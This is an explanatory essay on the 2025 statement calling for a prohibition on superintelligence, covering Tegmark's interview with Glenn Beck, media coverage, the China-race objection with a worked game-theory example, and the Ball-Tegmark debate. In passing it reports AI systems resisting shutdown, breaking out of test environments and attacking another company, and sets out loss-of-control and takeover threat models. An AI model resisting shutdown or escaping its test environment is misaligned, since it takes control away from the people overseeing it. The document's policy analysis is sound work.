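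Tegmark also compared AI companies to restaurants. He told Beck that when he visits an AI company and has lunch across the street, the restaurant has had to satisfy a health inspector before selling its first sandwich. He called exempting only AI companies from safety standards "corporate welfare". The phrase was well chosen, because conservatives who dislike regulation often dislike subsidies to big business even more, and Tegmark was inviting them to see a missing rule as a subsidy. He also conceded that people can argue about how efficient the FDA is, so he didn't have to defend a federal agency to Beck's audience.

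Tegmark overstated how free AI companies were from safety rules. Earlier that autumn, California's governor had signed two AI laws, which the Future of Life Institute described in its own October newsletter. One requires large developers to be open about their safety protocols and to report critical incidents, and the other requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide. Neither resembles a health inspection, because no official has to approve a model before its release, so Tegmark's main contrast still holds.

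A bigger problem is that the comparison supports a milder policy than the one Tegmark was promoting. A drug company may invent a new compound, make it and test it on animals and volunteers, and needs approval only to sell it, while the statement would forbid even building a superintelligence. Health inspectors look for known problems such as rats or a broken refrigerator, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a superintelligence will stay under control. Restaurants also don't have to show strong public support before they can serve food. Someone persuaded by the comparison might reasonably want licences for AI models and still decline to sign the statement. To support a prohibition, a listener has to believe that superintelligence is dangerous to build even in a laboratory, and he barely argued for that on Beck's show.

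### What listeners were asked to do

Before a commercial break, Beck told his audience that he had signed the statement alongside friends and people he disagreed with on almost everything. He said such different people had signed because the danger was so great: "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology." He gave FLI's web address and asked people to read and sign the statement.

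After the break he asked what the signatures were for. Tegmark said they would show worried people that they were not crazy and not alone. Many had told him they kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites or fearmongers. This is what the statement's preamble calls "common knowledge", and talk radio is good at producing it because each listener knows that many like-minded people are hearing the same thing. Tegmark added that people would unite in the same way if aliens landed and began shooting, a comparison he credited to Beck. He also cited a new FLI poll in which fewer than 5% of Americans wanted a race to superintelligence, and said it was being "shoved down our throat" anyway.

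Beck closed by reading the sentence again. "That's all you're signing," he said, and he asked listeners to pass it on. In June, during the fight over state AI laws, Bannon and Mike Davis had asked *War Room* viewers to call a senator or support a bill. Beck did not ask for either, and there was no bill to support. His request suited a statement whose immediate purpose was to be seen, but it gave listeners nothing more to do after they had signed.

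### Control, consent, power and faith

Loss of control was the gravest reason given for signing in the interview with Beck, but it had the least argument to support it. The summary on Glenn Beck's website asserts that superintelligence "cannot be controlled" and "WILL take power if we create it". During the interview, Beck said that such a system would be "running everything", and Tegmark answered "Exactly" three times. Neither explained how this would happen or cited an experiment. In June, however, Beck had told his listeners about a test in which an OpenAI model interfered with its own shutdown.

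Beck's "cannot" is also stronger than the statement he was asking people to sign. The statement's first condition supposes that scientists might one day agree on a safe and controllable way to build superintelligence. If control is impossible in principle, that condition can never be met and the prohibition is permanent. Beck may well want a permanent ban, but that is more than the statement requires its signatories to support.

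Beck's final warning was only partly about superintelligence. He said people need not fear AI if they kept it as a tool and stayed in charge of it, but too many would let their brains go soft and allow it to make their decisions. That could happen with an ordinary chatbot, and the remedy would be self-discipline. Altman had made a similar complaint in *The Merge*, where he admitted that he found it hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. Beck then said people would be slaves to general intelligence or superintelligence, without acknowledging that he had moved from a dependence people could end to one they could not. He also included general intelligence, which the statement would not prohibit.

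Most of the airtime went to other reasons, which would still apply if engineers had completely solved the control problem. The complaint that nobody had asked the public was about consent, as was Tegmark's description of "a bunch of dudes in San Francisco" who had drunk too much Red Bull deciding for everyone. The discussion of lobbyists and corporate welfare was about power, and Beck's remarks on creating God were about faith.

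The statement addresses only some of these concerns. Its first condition covers the fear of losing control and its second covers the complaint about consent, but nothing in it covers the complaint about power. If a single company built a superintelligence that scientists judged safe and voters welcomed, the statement would allow it, even though the company would be richer and stronger than any of the oligarchs Bannon was attacking. Bannon's reasons therefore fit the text less well than Beck's. He could still sign consistently, because a ban would stop the oligarchs for now, and perhaps he expects the public never to agree. The statement doesn't address religious objections like Allen's either, but people who hold them could sign for the same reasons.

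Other conservatives framed the subject differently. A writer for Blaze Media's quarterly magazine, who had spoken to Bannon and to AI researchers, divided the fight over AI into a "material" and a "spiritual" part. The three main material issues, which did not include a machine that nobody can shut down, were water for data centres, the price and supply of electricity, and jobs.

Tegmark tailored his case to Beck's audience. He spoke as a father, said "we Americans" had won the Cold War, and brought in 1776 and Ronald Reagan. He said nothing about most of the harms that concern AI's critics on the left, such as biased algorithms. This was not dishonest, and he did still talk about extinction. He was also candid about the policy, since Beck read out the word "prohibition" twice while Tegmark was on the line. The risk is that people won over by arguments about consent and corporate welfare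 may be content with ordinary regulation, while FLI was counting them as supporters of something much stricter.

### How conservative outlets reported it

Blaze Media's article reshaped the interview more than either speaker had. It arranged Tegmark's remarks as four ways to "halt the AI overlords": reject the myth of inevitability, prefer control to chaos, call for regulation and amplify the public's voice. Under the second heading, the writer added that the United States was "finally back on top as a global superpower thanks to President Trump" and did not want to lose control either. Tegmark does not mention Trump in the transcript. The article also credits Tegmark with Beck's image of humans becoming slaves to a digital master.

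The article explains Altman's merge as a way to keep up with superhuman AI, though his stated reason was to avoid a conflict between species. More seriously, it describes the statement as a petition "aimed at holding AI developers accountable", without quoting the sentence or using the word "prohibition". Someone who read the article but skipped the broadcast would have thought Beck had signed a call for corporate responsibility.

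The youth organisation Turning Point USA, by contrast, published a straight news report. It quoted the demand with both conditions, copied the preamble's list of worries and gave the poll results. It named Wozniak and Branson first, then Bengio and Hinton. Bannon and Beck came later, in the same paragraph as Rice, Prince Harry and Mary Robinson. The report did not quote the two men, suggest that readers should follow them, or mention cyborgs or God. It gave readers a more accurate idea of the statement than Beck's own company did.

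Fox's coverage seems to have focused on control. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted the line "'Controllable' is the key word there" to promote a Fox segment. The speaker went on to say that AI could "fly off the handle" and leave its makers helpless. FLI picked the excerpt, so it may not represent the whole segment, but a Fox audience heard loss of control described in roughly the sense researchers intend.

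The mainstream press was more interested in the celebrities. Bloomberg put Prince Harry and Hinton in its headline and named Bannon third in its opening sentence, after the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. It then summarised the demand as a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. This left out the condition that the public also agree, which Tegmark had spent much of his time with Beck defending.

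## How did the signers answer the argument that China would build it first?

For a nationalist, the hardest objection to the statement is that China might ignore the prohibition while the United States obeys it. Chinese engineers would then build superintelligence, perhaps a little later than American ones would have, and Americans would still run the risk of a machine that nobody can shut down. If its makers could control it, they would answer to the Chinese Communist Party, which would then hold the power that the United States had given up.

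In June 2025 Axios described the choice as keeping America's lead in AI or facing "the possibility of a world dominated by communist China", and said that Trump and Joe Biden both believed this. Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that a Chinese lead could produce AI built to serve the Communist Party, and pointed to China's surveillance and internet censorship. Even people who want a worldwide halt concede part of the objection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

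### Two races

On both programmes, Tegmark answered that America and China are running two races, one for dominance and one to superintelligence, and should want to win only the first. He told Glenn Beck that the race for dominance is economic, military, technological and cultural, and that each country runs it by building tools it can control. He called the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" because the winner would lose control of what it had built and both countries would lose their power. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to let this happen. Beck put it more bluntly, calling the Chinese "control freaks" who would know that the machine would be running their country.

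This is a clever reply, because people who fear that China will build superintelligence first assume that whoever builds it will be able to use it. If nobody can, there is no advantage in being first. Tegmark made an earlier version of the argument in a 2024 essay for the Future of Life Institute, where he called the contest over artificial general intelligence a "hopium war", driven by false hope that its winner could control the result. Mark Beall, another signer, drew the same distinction in his House testimony of June 2025. He wanted America to win the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration", but said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived".

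The reply only works if Beijing also believes that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Tegmark inferred this from the Party's love of control, but the same trait could lead the Party to pursue superintelligence. A party that wants to supervise more than a billion people would have more use for an obedient superintelligence than almost any other government, so it might accept a larger risk to get one. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control, meaning control over people. Tegmark's argument requires Chinese leaders to worry about whether humans can control the machines. A machine that escaped all human control would also escape the Party, but leaders who care a great deal about their own power could still misjudge that risk.

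The races are also hard to separate in practice because they depend on the same chips, researchers and companies. A company that improves its programming tool until the tool can work for days without supervision is competing for customers and may also be getting closer to superintelligence. Beall's plan to speed up in one race and stop in the other requires someone to define the boundary between them.

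### The jailed scientist and the Cold War

Tegmark's evidence about China was the case of He Jiankui, who had edited genes rather than cloned anyone. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, but that shows little about how Beijing would treat a project it wanted. Plenty of officials in both countries expect AI to decide a war, but generals didn't expect that of gene-edited babies. Tegmark needed an example of China giving up something it thought would make it stronger than America, and he didn't offer one.

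His Cold War example is a closer match, because it involves rival powers and an enormous prize. He told Beck that America and the Soviet Union raced for dominance, and America won, but that they declined a second race to see who could put the most nuclear craters in the other's territory. (The rush transcript has "nuclear creators".) He said trust wasn't necessary because each side knew that nuclear war was suicide: "We knew that they knew, and vice-versa." His argument again relies on common knowledge, this time between governments.

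But the superpowers only refrained from firing their nuclear weapons. They built tens of thousands of them, and the statement would prohibit building superintelligence. Tegmark could answer that building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing a weapon, which is fair if the machine is bound to escape human control. Even then, the cases differ because a government could train an AI system in secret, and its rival might learn of it too late. Each superpower would have seen a nuclear attack within minutes and could have hit back, so neither had to trust the other's promise not to attack.

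The superpowers wanted inspections when they agreed to limit their weapons. The 1987 treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to scrap medium-range missiles let each country inspect the other's sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent for Tegmark. It banned the development of a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, even though Soviet leaders presumably knew that epidemics cross borders.

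### Bannon would rather cut China off

Bannon supported the ban but did not share Tegmark's confidence that China would choose restraint. In October 2025 he doubted that China's leaders were rational enough to hold back for their own good, and he wanted to leave them no choice by cutting the country off from American money, chips and training.

His answer is more consistent with his signature than it may seem. If cutting off China's chips worked, America could stop without being overtaken, and nobody would have to trust the Party. But the cut-off would have to last as long as the ban, which might be decades, and shortages give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips.

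Chip controls also appeal to people who want America to build superintelligence first. By November 2026 Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips, while licensing some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Trump administration wanted to keep America's lead. Bannon's policy differs from this only if the embargo on China comes with a prohibition on building superintelligence in America.

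### An illustration with numbers

A small example with invented numbers can test whether shared knowledge is enough. America and China each decide whether to race for superintelligence. Building it first is worth 100, and being beaten is worth −50. If either country builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 1,000, and p is the same whether one or both build it. If both race, each wins half the time, so without a catastrophe each can expect 25, the average of 100 and −50. If neither races, both get 0.

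| America's expected result | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America refrains | 0 | −50(1−p) − 1,000p |
| America races | 100(1−p) − 1,000p | 25(1−p) − 1,000p |

If China refrains, racing is worth 100 − 1,100p to America, which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Above that point America does better by refraining too, and Tegmark is right that self-interest is reason enough, without any affection for Beijing.

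If China races, the risk of catastrophe is the same whatever America does, so it gives America no reason to hold back. Racing is then better for America by 75(1−p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. China faces the same choice. When p is above 9%, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Below 9%, each should race whatever the other does. Between about 2.4% and 9%, both race even though both would be better off if neither did.

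The example also shows how confident each country must be that the other will refrain. If p is 10%, America should refrain only if it is at least 87% sure that China will too. That threshold falls to one-third if p is 20%, and to about 8% if p is 50%. So a country that knows the danger is high needs much less trust in the other, but it can do without trust entirely only if catastrophe is certain. Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" implies that catastrophe is nearly certain.

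Signers disagree about the risk. At a panel he held in spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Tegmark thought the danger was probably much higher than 20% if companies pressed on without regulation. Both figures differ slightly from p, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. If p were in Hinton's range, each government in the example would need to be somewhere between fairly hopeful and very sure of the other.

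The American and Chinese governments would also have to agree about the danger. If Beijing put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it would race regardless. An American president who knew this would race too, even if he put the chance at 50%. He couldn't learn what Xi Jinping believes from FLI's list of signatories.

Changing the assumptions can help either side. Hurrying probably makes a catastrophe more likely, which the example ignores. If the risk were 20% with China building alone and 26% or more with both racing, America would do better to refrain even while China raced. That six-point difference is small enough that a signer could reasonably favour stopping alone. But Bannon might think defeat by China would be far worse than −50. At −500, the confidence America needs at a 20% risk doubles from one-third to two-thirds.

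### What verification would add

In the example, verification would make restraint easier to sustain. It would give each government evidence that the other was refraining, and it would reduce the reward for cheating, because a government that discovered a secret project early could resume its own work before it lost.

Scher and Abecassis's proposal describes in detail how to do this. They and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, and they present their treaty as a practical version of what the statement demands. Tegmark says that trust isn't necessary, while Scher and colleagues agree that it is lacking and conclude that verification must take its place.

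Under the treaty, America and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

Inspectors could enforce these limits because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a leading model. Governments would find existing chips through company reports, supply records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers, and track new ones as factories made them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access,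 to check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

This ban is much broader than the sentence Bannon and Beck signed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is not a superintelligence, but it took an estimated 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train larger replacements. The proposal sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous. A signer who expected ordinary AI progress to continue could reasonably feel misled by this version of the policy.

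Better algorithms can also bring progress without extra chips, so the treaty would restrict some research. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people with a new idea than a data centre. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also admit that it would give up America's technological lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The policy writer Dean Ball feared something similar when he objected that a ban would need a global authority.

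Bannon's approach could make theirs harder to carry out. Tracking new chips is feasible because a few companies dominate their production, but cutting China off from those chips encourages it to build a separate supply chain that would be harder for foreigners to monitor. Joint verification would also probably mean Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which Bannon seems unlikely to defend on *War Room*. Beall was more open to the idea, telling Congress that with appropriate verification "maybe there could be a deal".

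### How Chinese officials and companies talk about it

When Tegmark spoke to Beck, there was already evidence that Chinese regulators took loss of control seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. The framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The regulator's expanded version in September 2025, a month before the statement, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

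Two Chinese signers are also connected to policy. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, is a member. At the Sanders panel, Zeng said nobody had scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue called the story of a race between America and China inaccurate and said that if one country was unsafe, all were. But both men are academics whose role in government is advisory. Zeng also hoped that a scientific breakthrough might one day produce a "super altruistic" AI.

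Official Chinese warnings about AI became stronger in 2026. In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

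None of these texts announces that China will forgo superintelligence. The *Qiushi* warning does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it for the journal's own opinion. In a July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), 钟 (2026) discussed OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and attacked another company. The commentary treated loss of control as a real risk, but said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer, and blamed America's lax approach to safety. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security listed six main dangers from AI, including one to the political regime, while Beijing rejected the American calls. Tegmark was right that the Party fears losing control, but so far it seems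 to have concluded that it needs better controls, and it has shown no public interest in a ban.

Chinese companies give Tegmark less support. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have come to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If so, they may not think they are in what Tegmark calls a suicide race, even while they work on something that could start it. Their models already cause control problems on a small scale. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

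Common knowledge among experts has produced little restraint so far. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, criticises scientists and officials from both countries for nodding gravely at warnings of extinction and then going back to competing when the conference ends. In a June 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the two powers, though he was writing about AI in general (Ferguson 2026).

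The American and Chinese governments did begin to talk about AI. *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, published by Mint, describes plans for a dialogue on "superintelligence" covering tests of advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged Trump to help keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

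Frudd (2026) explains in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for artificial intelligence in general, so these talks are easily mistaken for negotiations about the kind of system that FLI wants to prohibit. Bessent, like Tegmark, separated competition with China from shared safety rules, but he counted the "SI race" as competition, saying, "We must stay ahead."

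## How did the White House and its technology allies respond?

The closest thing to a White House response came from Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser. He called the statement a "Stop AI" letter and endorsed a critique of it by Dean Ball, who had left the White House that summer. David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, was occupied with a louder dispute that had started before the statement and mostly concerned other people.

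Ball, now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, had been senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the think tank's profile *Dean Ball* (2026). He helped write America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main document on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded a month before the launch, he put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, "maybe 90%".

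Mowshowitz, who paraphrases the "Stop AI" remark, says Krishnan doesn't expect even AGI any time soon. Mowshowitz argues that, by the critics' own forecasts, they would give up almost nothing for years under the ban. His argument is therefore much stronger against Krishnan than against Ball.

"Stop AI" is a wrong description of the sentence that Bannon and Beck signed, because the sentence does not restrict tool AI. The label more fairly describes the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, which would bar companies from training larger replacements for today's models. Whether it fits therefore depends on how lawmakers would turn the sentence into law, which is the question Ball addressed.

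### How a ban might lead to a monopoly

Ball called the statement "counterproductive and silly" and said that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a ban would need some form of global coordination strong enough to bind every country and company, because any that could ignore it would build superintelligence soon after that became possible.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, replied that people can declare what they value before they have a plan. He argued that the declaration shows them how many others care, and that specific proposals can come later. Tegmark made the same point with a comparison to child labour. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this was relevant. It seems somewhat relevant, because someone who wanted to end child labour knew roughly what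 enforcement would involve, whereas enforcing this ban could mean anything from licensing AI companies to creating a world authority. Two people who signed the statement could each reject the other's way of enforcing it.

Ball expected the ban to create a "sanctioned venue and institution" for developing superintelligence, run by a consortium of governments. Governments already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence", and they would now also control the most powerful technology ever conceived. He thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". The longest quotations from his post are in the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

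Ball thinks the statement's first condition would lead the authority set up to forbid superintelligence to build it. In his view, scientists can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. If the ban stops everyone else from doing that, only an officially approved group could, and it would have a monopoly.

Ball said that he would have remained silent if the statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until proven safe" part concerned him because, to him, it amounts to an order to set up the laboratory. His remark surprised several signers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that FLI had probably meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Most readers would take it that way, since a ban that can end is milder than a permanent one. Mowshowitz suspects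 that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too. Mowshowitz is probably right, because a permanent ban would need the same worldwide enforcement that Ball complained about first.

Alexander also asked why even the arrangement Ball described would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz pressed the same point. As he understood them, Ball and Krishnan offered only a choice between building superintelligence about as soon as anyone could and creating a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He said the first didn't feel like a nice policy to sign either, and denied that opposing it commits anyone to the second.

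Mowshowitz is right about the logic, though he doesn't say what a third option would be. The best candidate is probably an authority that inspects and forbids but builds nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, and it has no weapons of its own. The treaty of Scher and colleagues is closer to this than to Ball's government laboratory. Its inspectors would have a lot of power over chips and research, which Ball could reasonably dislike. But it would avoid the worst part of his scenario, because nobody would possess a superintelligence. His problem would return only when somebody wanted to lift the ban and needed evidence that this was safe.

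### Can anyone show safety without building it?

Ball said he didn't understand how existing safety research could proceed under the ban. A participant whom Mowshowitz names only as Simeon disagreed, saying that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove a system safe before they build it. He also thought that Ball had imagined a needlessly bad version of the policy, and that other versions could provide as much safety with much less centralisation.

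Mowshowitz was on the same side but didn't accept the part about proof. He thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because never building it would also have large downsides. His view is sensible, but it makes the first condition harder to interpret, because scientists who agree that a risk is 1% may still disagree about whether 1% counts as safe.

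Tegmark has done some relevant research without a superintelligence. He and three MIT graduate students tried to calculate how often people would lose control if they relied on a chain of AI systems, each supervising a more capable one. By his account, control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. The calculation covers only one method and relies on assumptions about systems that don't exist. But it shows that researchers can learn something about control in advance. In this case they found a reason to worry, and it's much harder to see how a calculation like this could persuade most scientists to lift a ban. Ball's objection is therefore weaker against research that looks for dangers than against research that would have to rule them out.

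He himself preferred practical, incremental work. He likes measures that would be worth having under many different forecasts, such as safeguards that make AI products more reliable today and also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz favours such work too, but he doesn't expect it to be enough and sees no reason why it should take the place of a public declaration.

### What Tegmark defended when he debated Ball

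Ball and Tegmark continued the argument late in 2025 on *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, wants the public to take extinction from AI seriously. The fullest record is the transcript in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, re-released the debate on 10 December as *Superintelligence* (2025).

Ball first argued that a ban would require a law defining superintelligence, and he expected any definition to cover things that people want. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, is better than any human at legal reasoning and coding, and speeds up AI research itself. He guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 and would not pose the risks that worry Tegmark. In practice, he said, a ban would mean that the government permits GPT-6 and then decides that GPT-7 is too scary.

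Ball's imagined system might not be a superintelligence in the statement's sense, because it would have to beat people at "essentially all" tasks and he lists only some of them. Jeffrey Ladish, who signed the statement and whose organisation ran the shutdown test that Beck described in June, takes the definition to include persuasion, hacking and politics, so a machine that was brilliant at mathematics and law but poor at these would stay legal. But Ball's system also speeds up AI research, so on Mowshowitz's broader reading of the ban it could be illegal for what it might build. These conflicting results support Ball's complaint about vagueness.

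Tegmark answered that the law would be "quite easy to write" because it needn't define superintelligence. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration would list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the American government. A company would then have to convince independent experts that its system was very unlikely to cause these harms, and the agency would turn it away until it could.

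Ball immediately noticed that this was a different proposal and asked whether Tegmark now wanted a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark said his idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech". At the end, Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. The criticism was fair, because Tegmark's comparison with medicines again supported a milder policy than the statement's.

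Tegmark also made two better comparisons than the one with medicines. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to calculate the risk of a meltdown before it gets permission to start. Tegmark gave the limit as one meltdown in 10,000 years, which is closer to a regulator's target than to a legal requirement. Laboratories that want to make viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research, need special facilities and advance approval. Tegmark compared this research to the automated AI researchers that Sam Altman hopes to build, and asked why only the biological version should have binding rules. In both examples the government steps in before the dangerous thing exists, which is what the statement demands. Reactor engineers have an advantage over AI developers, however, because they understand reactors well enough to calculate how they might fail.

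Tegmark also repeated his mistaken story about thalidomide and again called the babies "American", so Beck's rush transcript probably recorded that word correctly. The true history would have been a better argument against Ball, who thinks that rules should follow experience.

### Reacting afterwards or preventing beforehand

Ball described how industry standards usually develop in the United States. Companies release a technology, people discover its harms, courts award damages, and the industry gradually settles on standards that governments later write into law. He expected standards for general AI models to develop this way over the next decade or longer. In his view, regulators who try to write standards first, without experience, tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome rules.

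Tegmark agreed that this had worked for fire and for cars. He argued that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage later. When Ball said that companies remain liable for the harm they do, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball had already conceded that lawsuits handle extreme risks badly. He said that a model that helped cause a pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage and bankrupt its maker, leaving most victims uncompensated.

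Ball's practical alternative for some dangers was to regulate the physical steps a criminal would need to take. Someone who designs a virus with AI still has to order the genetic material, so the government can make suppliers screen orders for pathogens. Ball had worked on such policies under Trump. Screening seems a good way to reduce biological risk, and it doesn't require officials to judge every AI model. It offers much less protection against an AI system that has its own goals and can look for a route nobody has thought to guard.

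Ball also doubted that any company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, and thought the company would call Washington instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it did. A developer also can't rely on keeping a model off the market to prevent harm, since the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in 2026 did so after breaking out of a test.

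The two men also disagreed about what happens when AI improves AI. Ball pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and that no such loop has got out of control. Tegmark replied that people were part of all those loops and slowed them down. He compared a loop without people to a nuclear chain reaction, in which one splitting atom leads to two, then four, then eight. Ball's examples are a reason for caution about Tegmark's scenario, but they are little evidence of how fast the new loop would run, because they all involved people and AI companies are trying to take the people out.

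### One in ten thousand or nine in ten

Shapira asked both men for the probability that AI takes control and kills a large part of humanity if governments add no further rules. Ball said 0.01% "or something like that". Tegmark put the probability of losing control at over 90%. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. The figure is therefore not a real forecast, but he clearly thinks the danger is very small.

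Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives depends on how likely it is to kill everyone. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is an average loss of 800,000 lives, about as many people as die worldwide in five days. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease, a ban that delayed it by a few weeks would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At a 90% chance, the average loss is 7.2 billion lives, and even a century's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. This rough calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that the ban works and that superintelligence would cure people if it didn't kill them.

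Shapira concluded that the two men's policies follow from their probabilities, and that they would propose similar rules if they agreed on 25% or 40%. Shapira is partly right, but one of Ball's objections doesn't depend on the number. Ball feared that people would use any licensing agency to block useful technology. He imagined the nine justices of the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He expected them to clear a good model unanimously, and that outcome wouldn't worry him, though he wouldn't support such a law. But a board of union representatives and other interested groups, told to consider lost jobs, might well reject the same model.

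Asked whether this could happen, Tegmark said, "I totally agree." He suggested starting with one very light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its system won't overthrow the American government. Ball had said earlier that he might support asking companies for specific guarantees about their models, and that a statement along those lines would not have provoked his "visceral negative reaction". So the two came fairly close to agreeing on a narrow test for takeover. But a narrower test offers less to Bannon, whose main complaints are about jobs and who owns the technology. A populist might want something close to the board that Ball fears, which would have a say over jobs.

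Tegmark and Ball also agreed that the Action Plan was right not to mention superintelligence. Tegmark was pleased because the omission showed that AI tools could do a lot of good without superintelligence. Ball thought a document with so many authors could not settle what the word meant.

Ball feared tyranny most, even more than losing to China. He told Shapira to think of the Middle Ages. A few people would run the state because they controlled a tool of violence, a middle class would live off its legal privileges, and most people would have very little power over their own lives. This closely resembles Bannon's "techno-feudalism" and Beck's story about becoming a serf. Bannon expects the lords to be the owners of AI companies, whereas Ball thinks licensing would make such a society substantially more likely. Both could be right, since a licence can protect a large company from competitors,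 and what they fear could happen even if humans kept control of AI.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, had signed the statement but thought Ball made many strong points. He didn't like the idea of an FDA for AI. Like Ball, he took signers' repeated use of that comparison as a sign that the statement would be hard to turn into effective policy.

### Sacks and the people he called doomers

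Sacks made a broader objection. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said several companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another, contrary to predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

This was decent evidence against the scenario in which a single company suddenly pulls away from the rest, but the statement doesn't assume that scenario. Nor did it show that people could control a superintelligence. Close competition may even make control harder, because a company that is only slightly ahead risks losing its lead if it stops to check its work.

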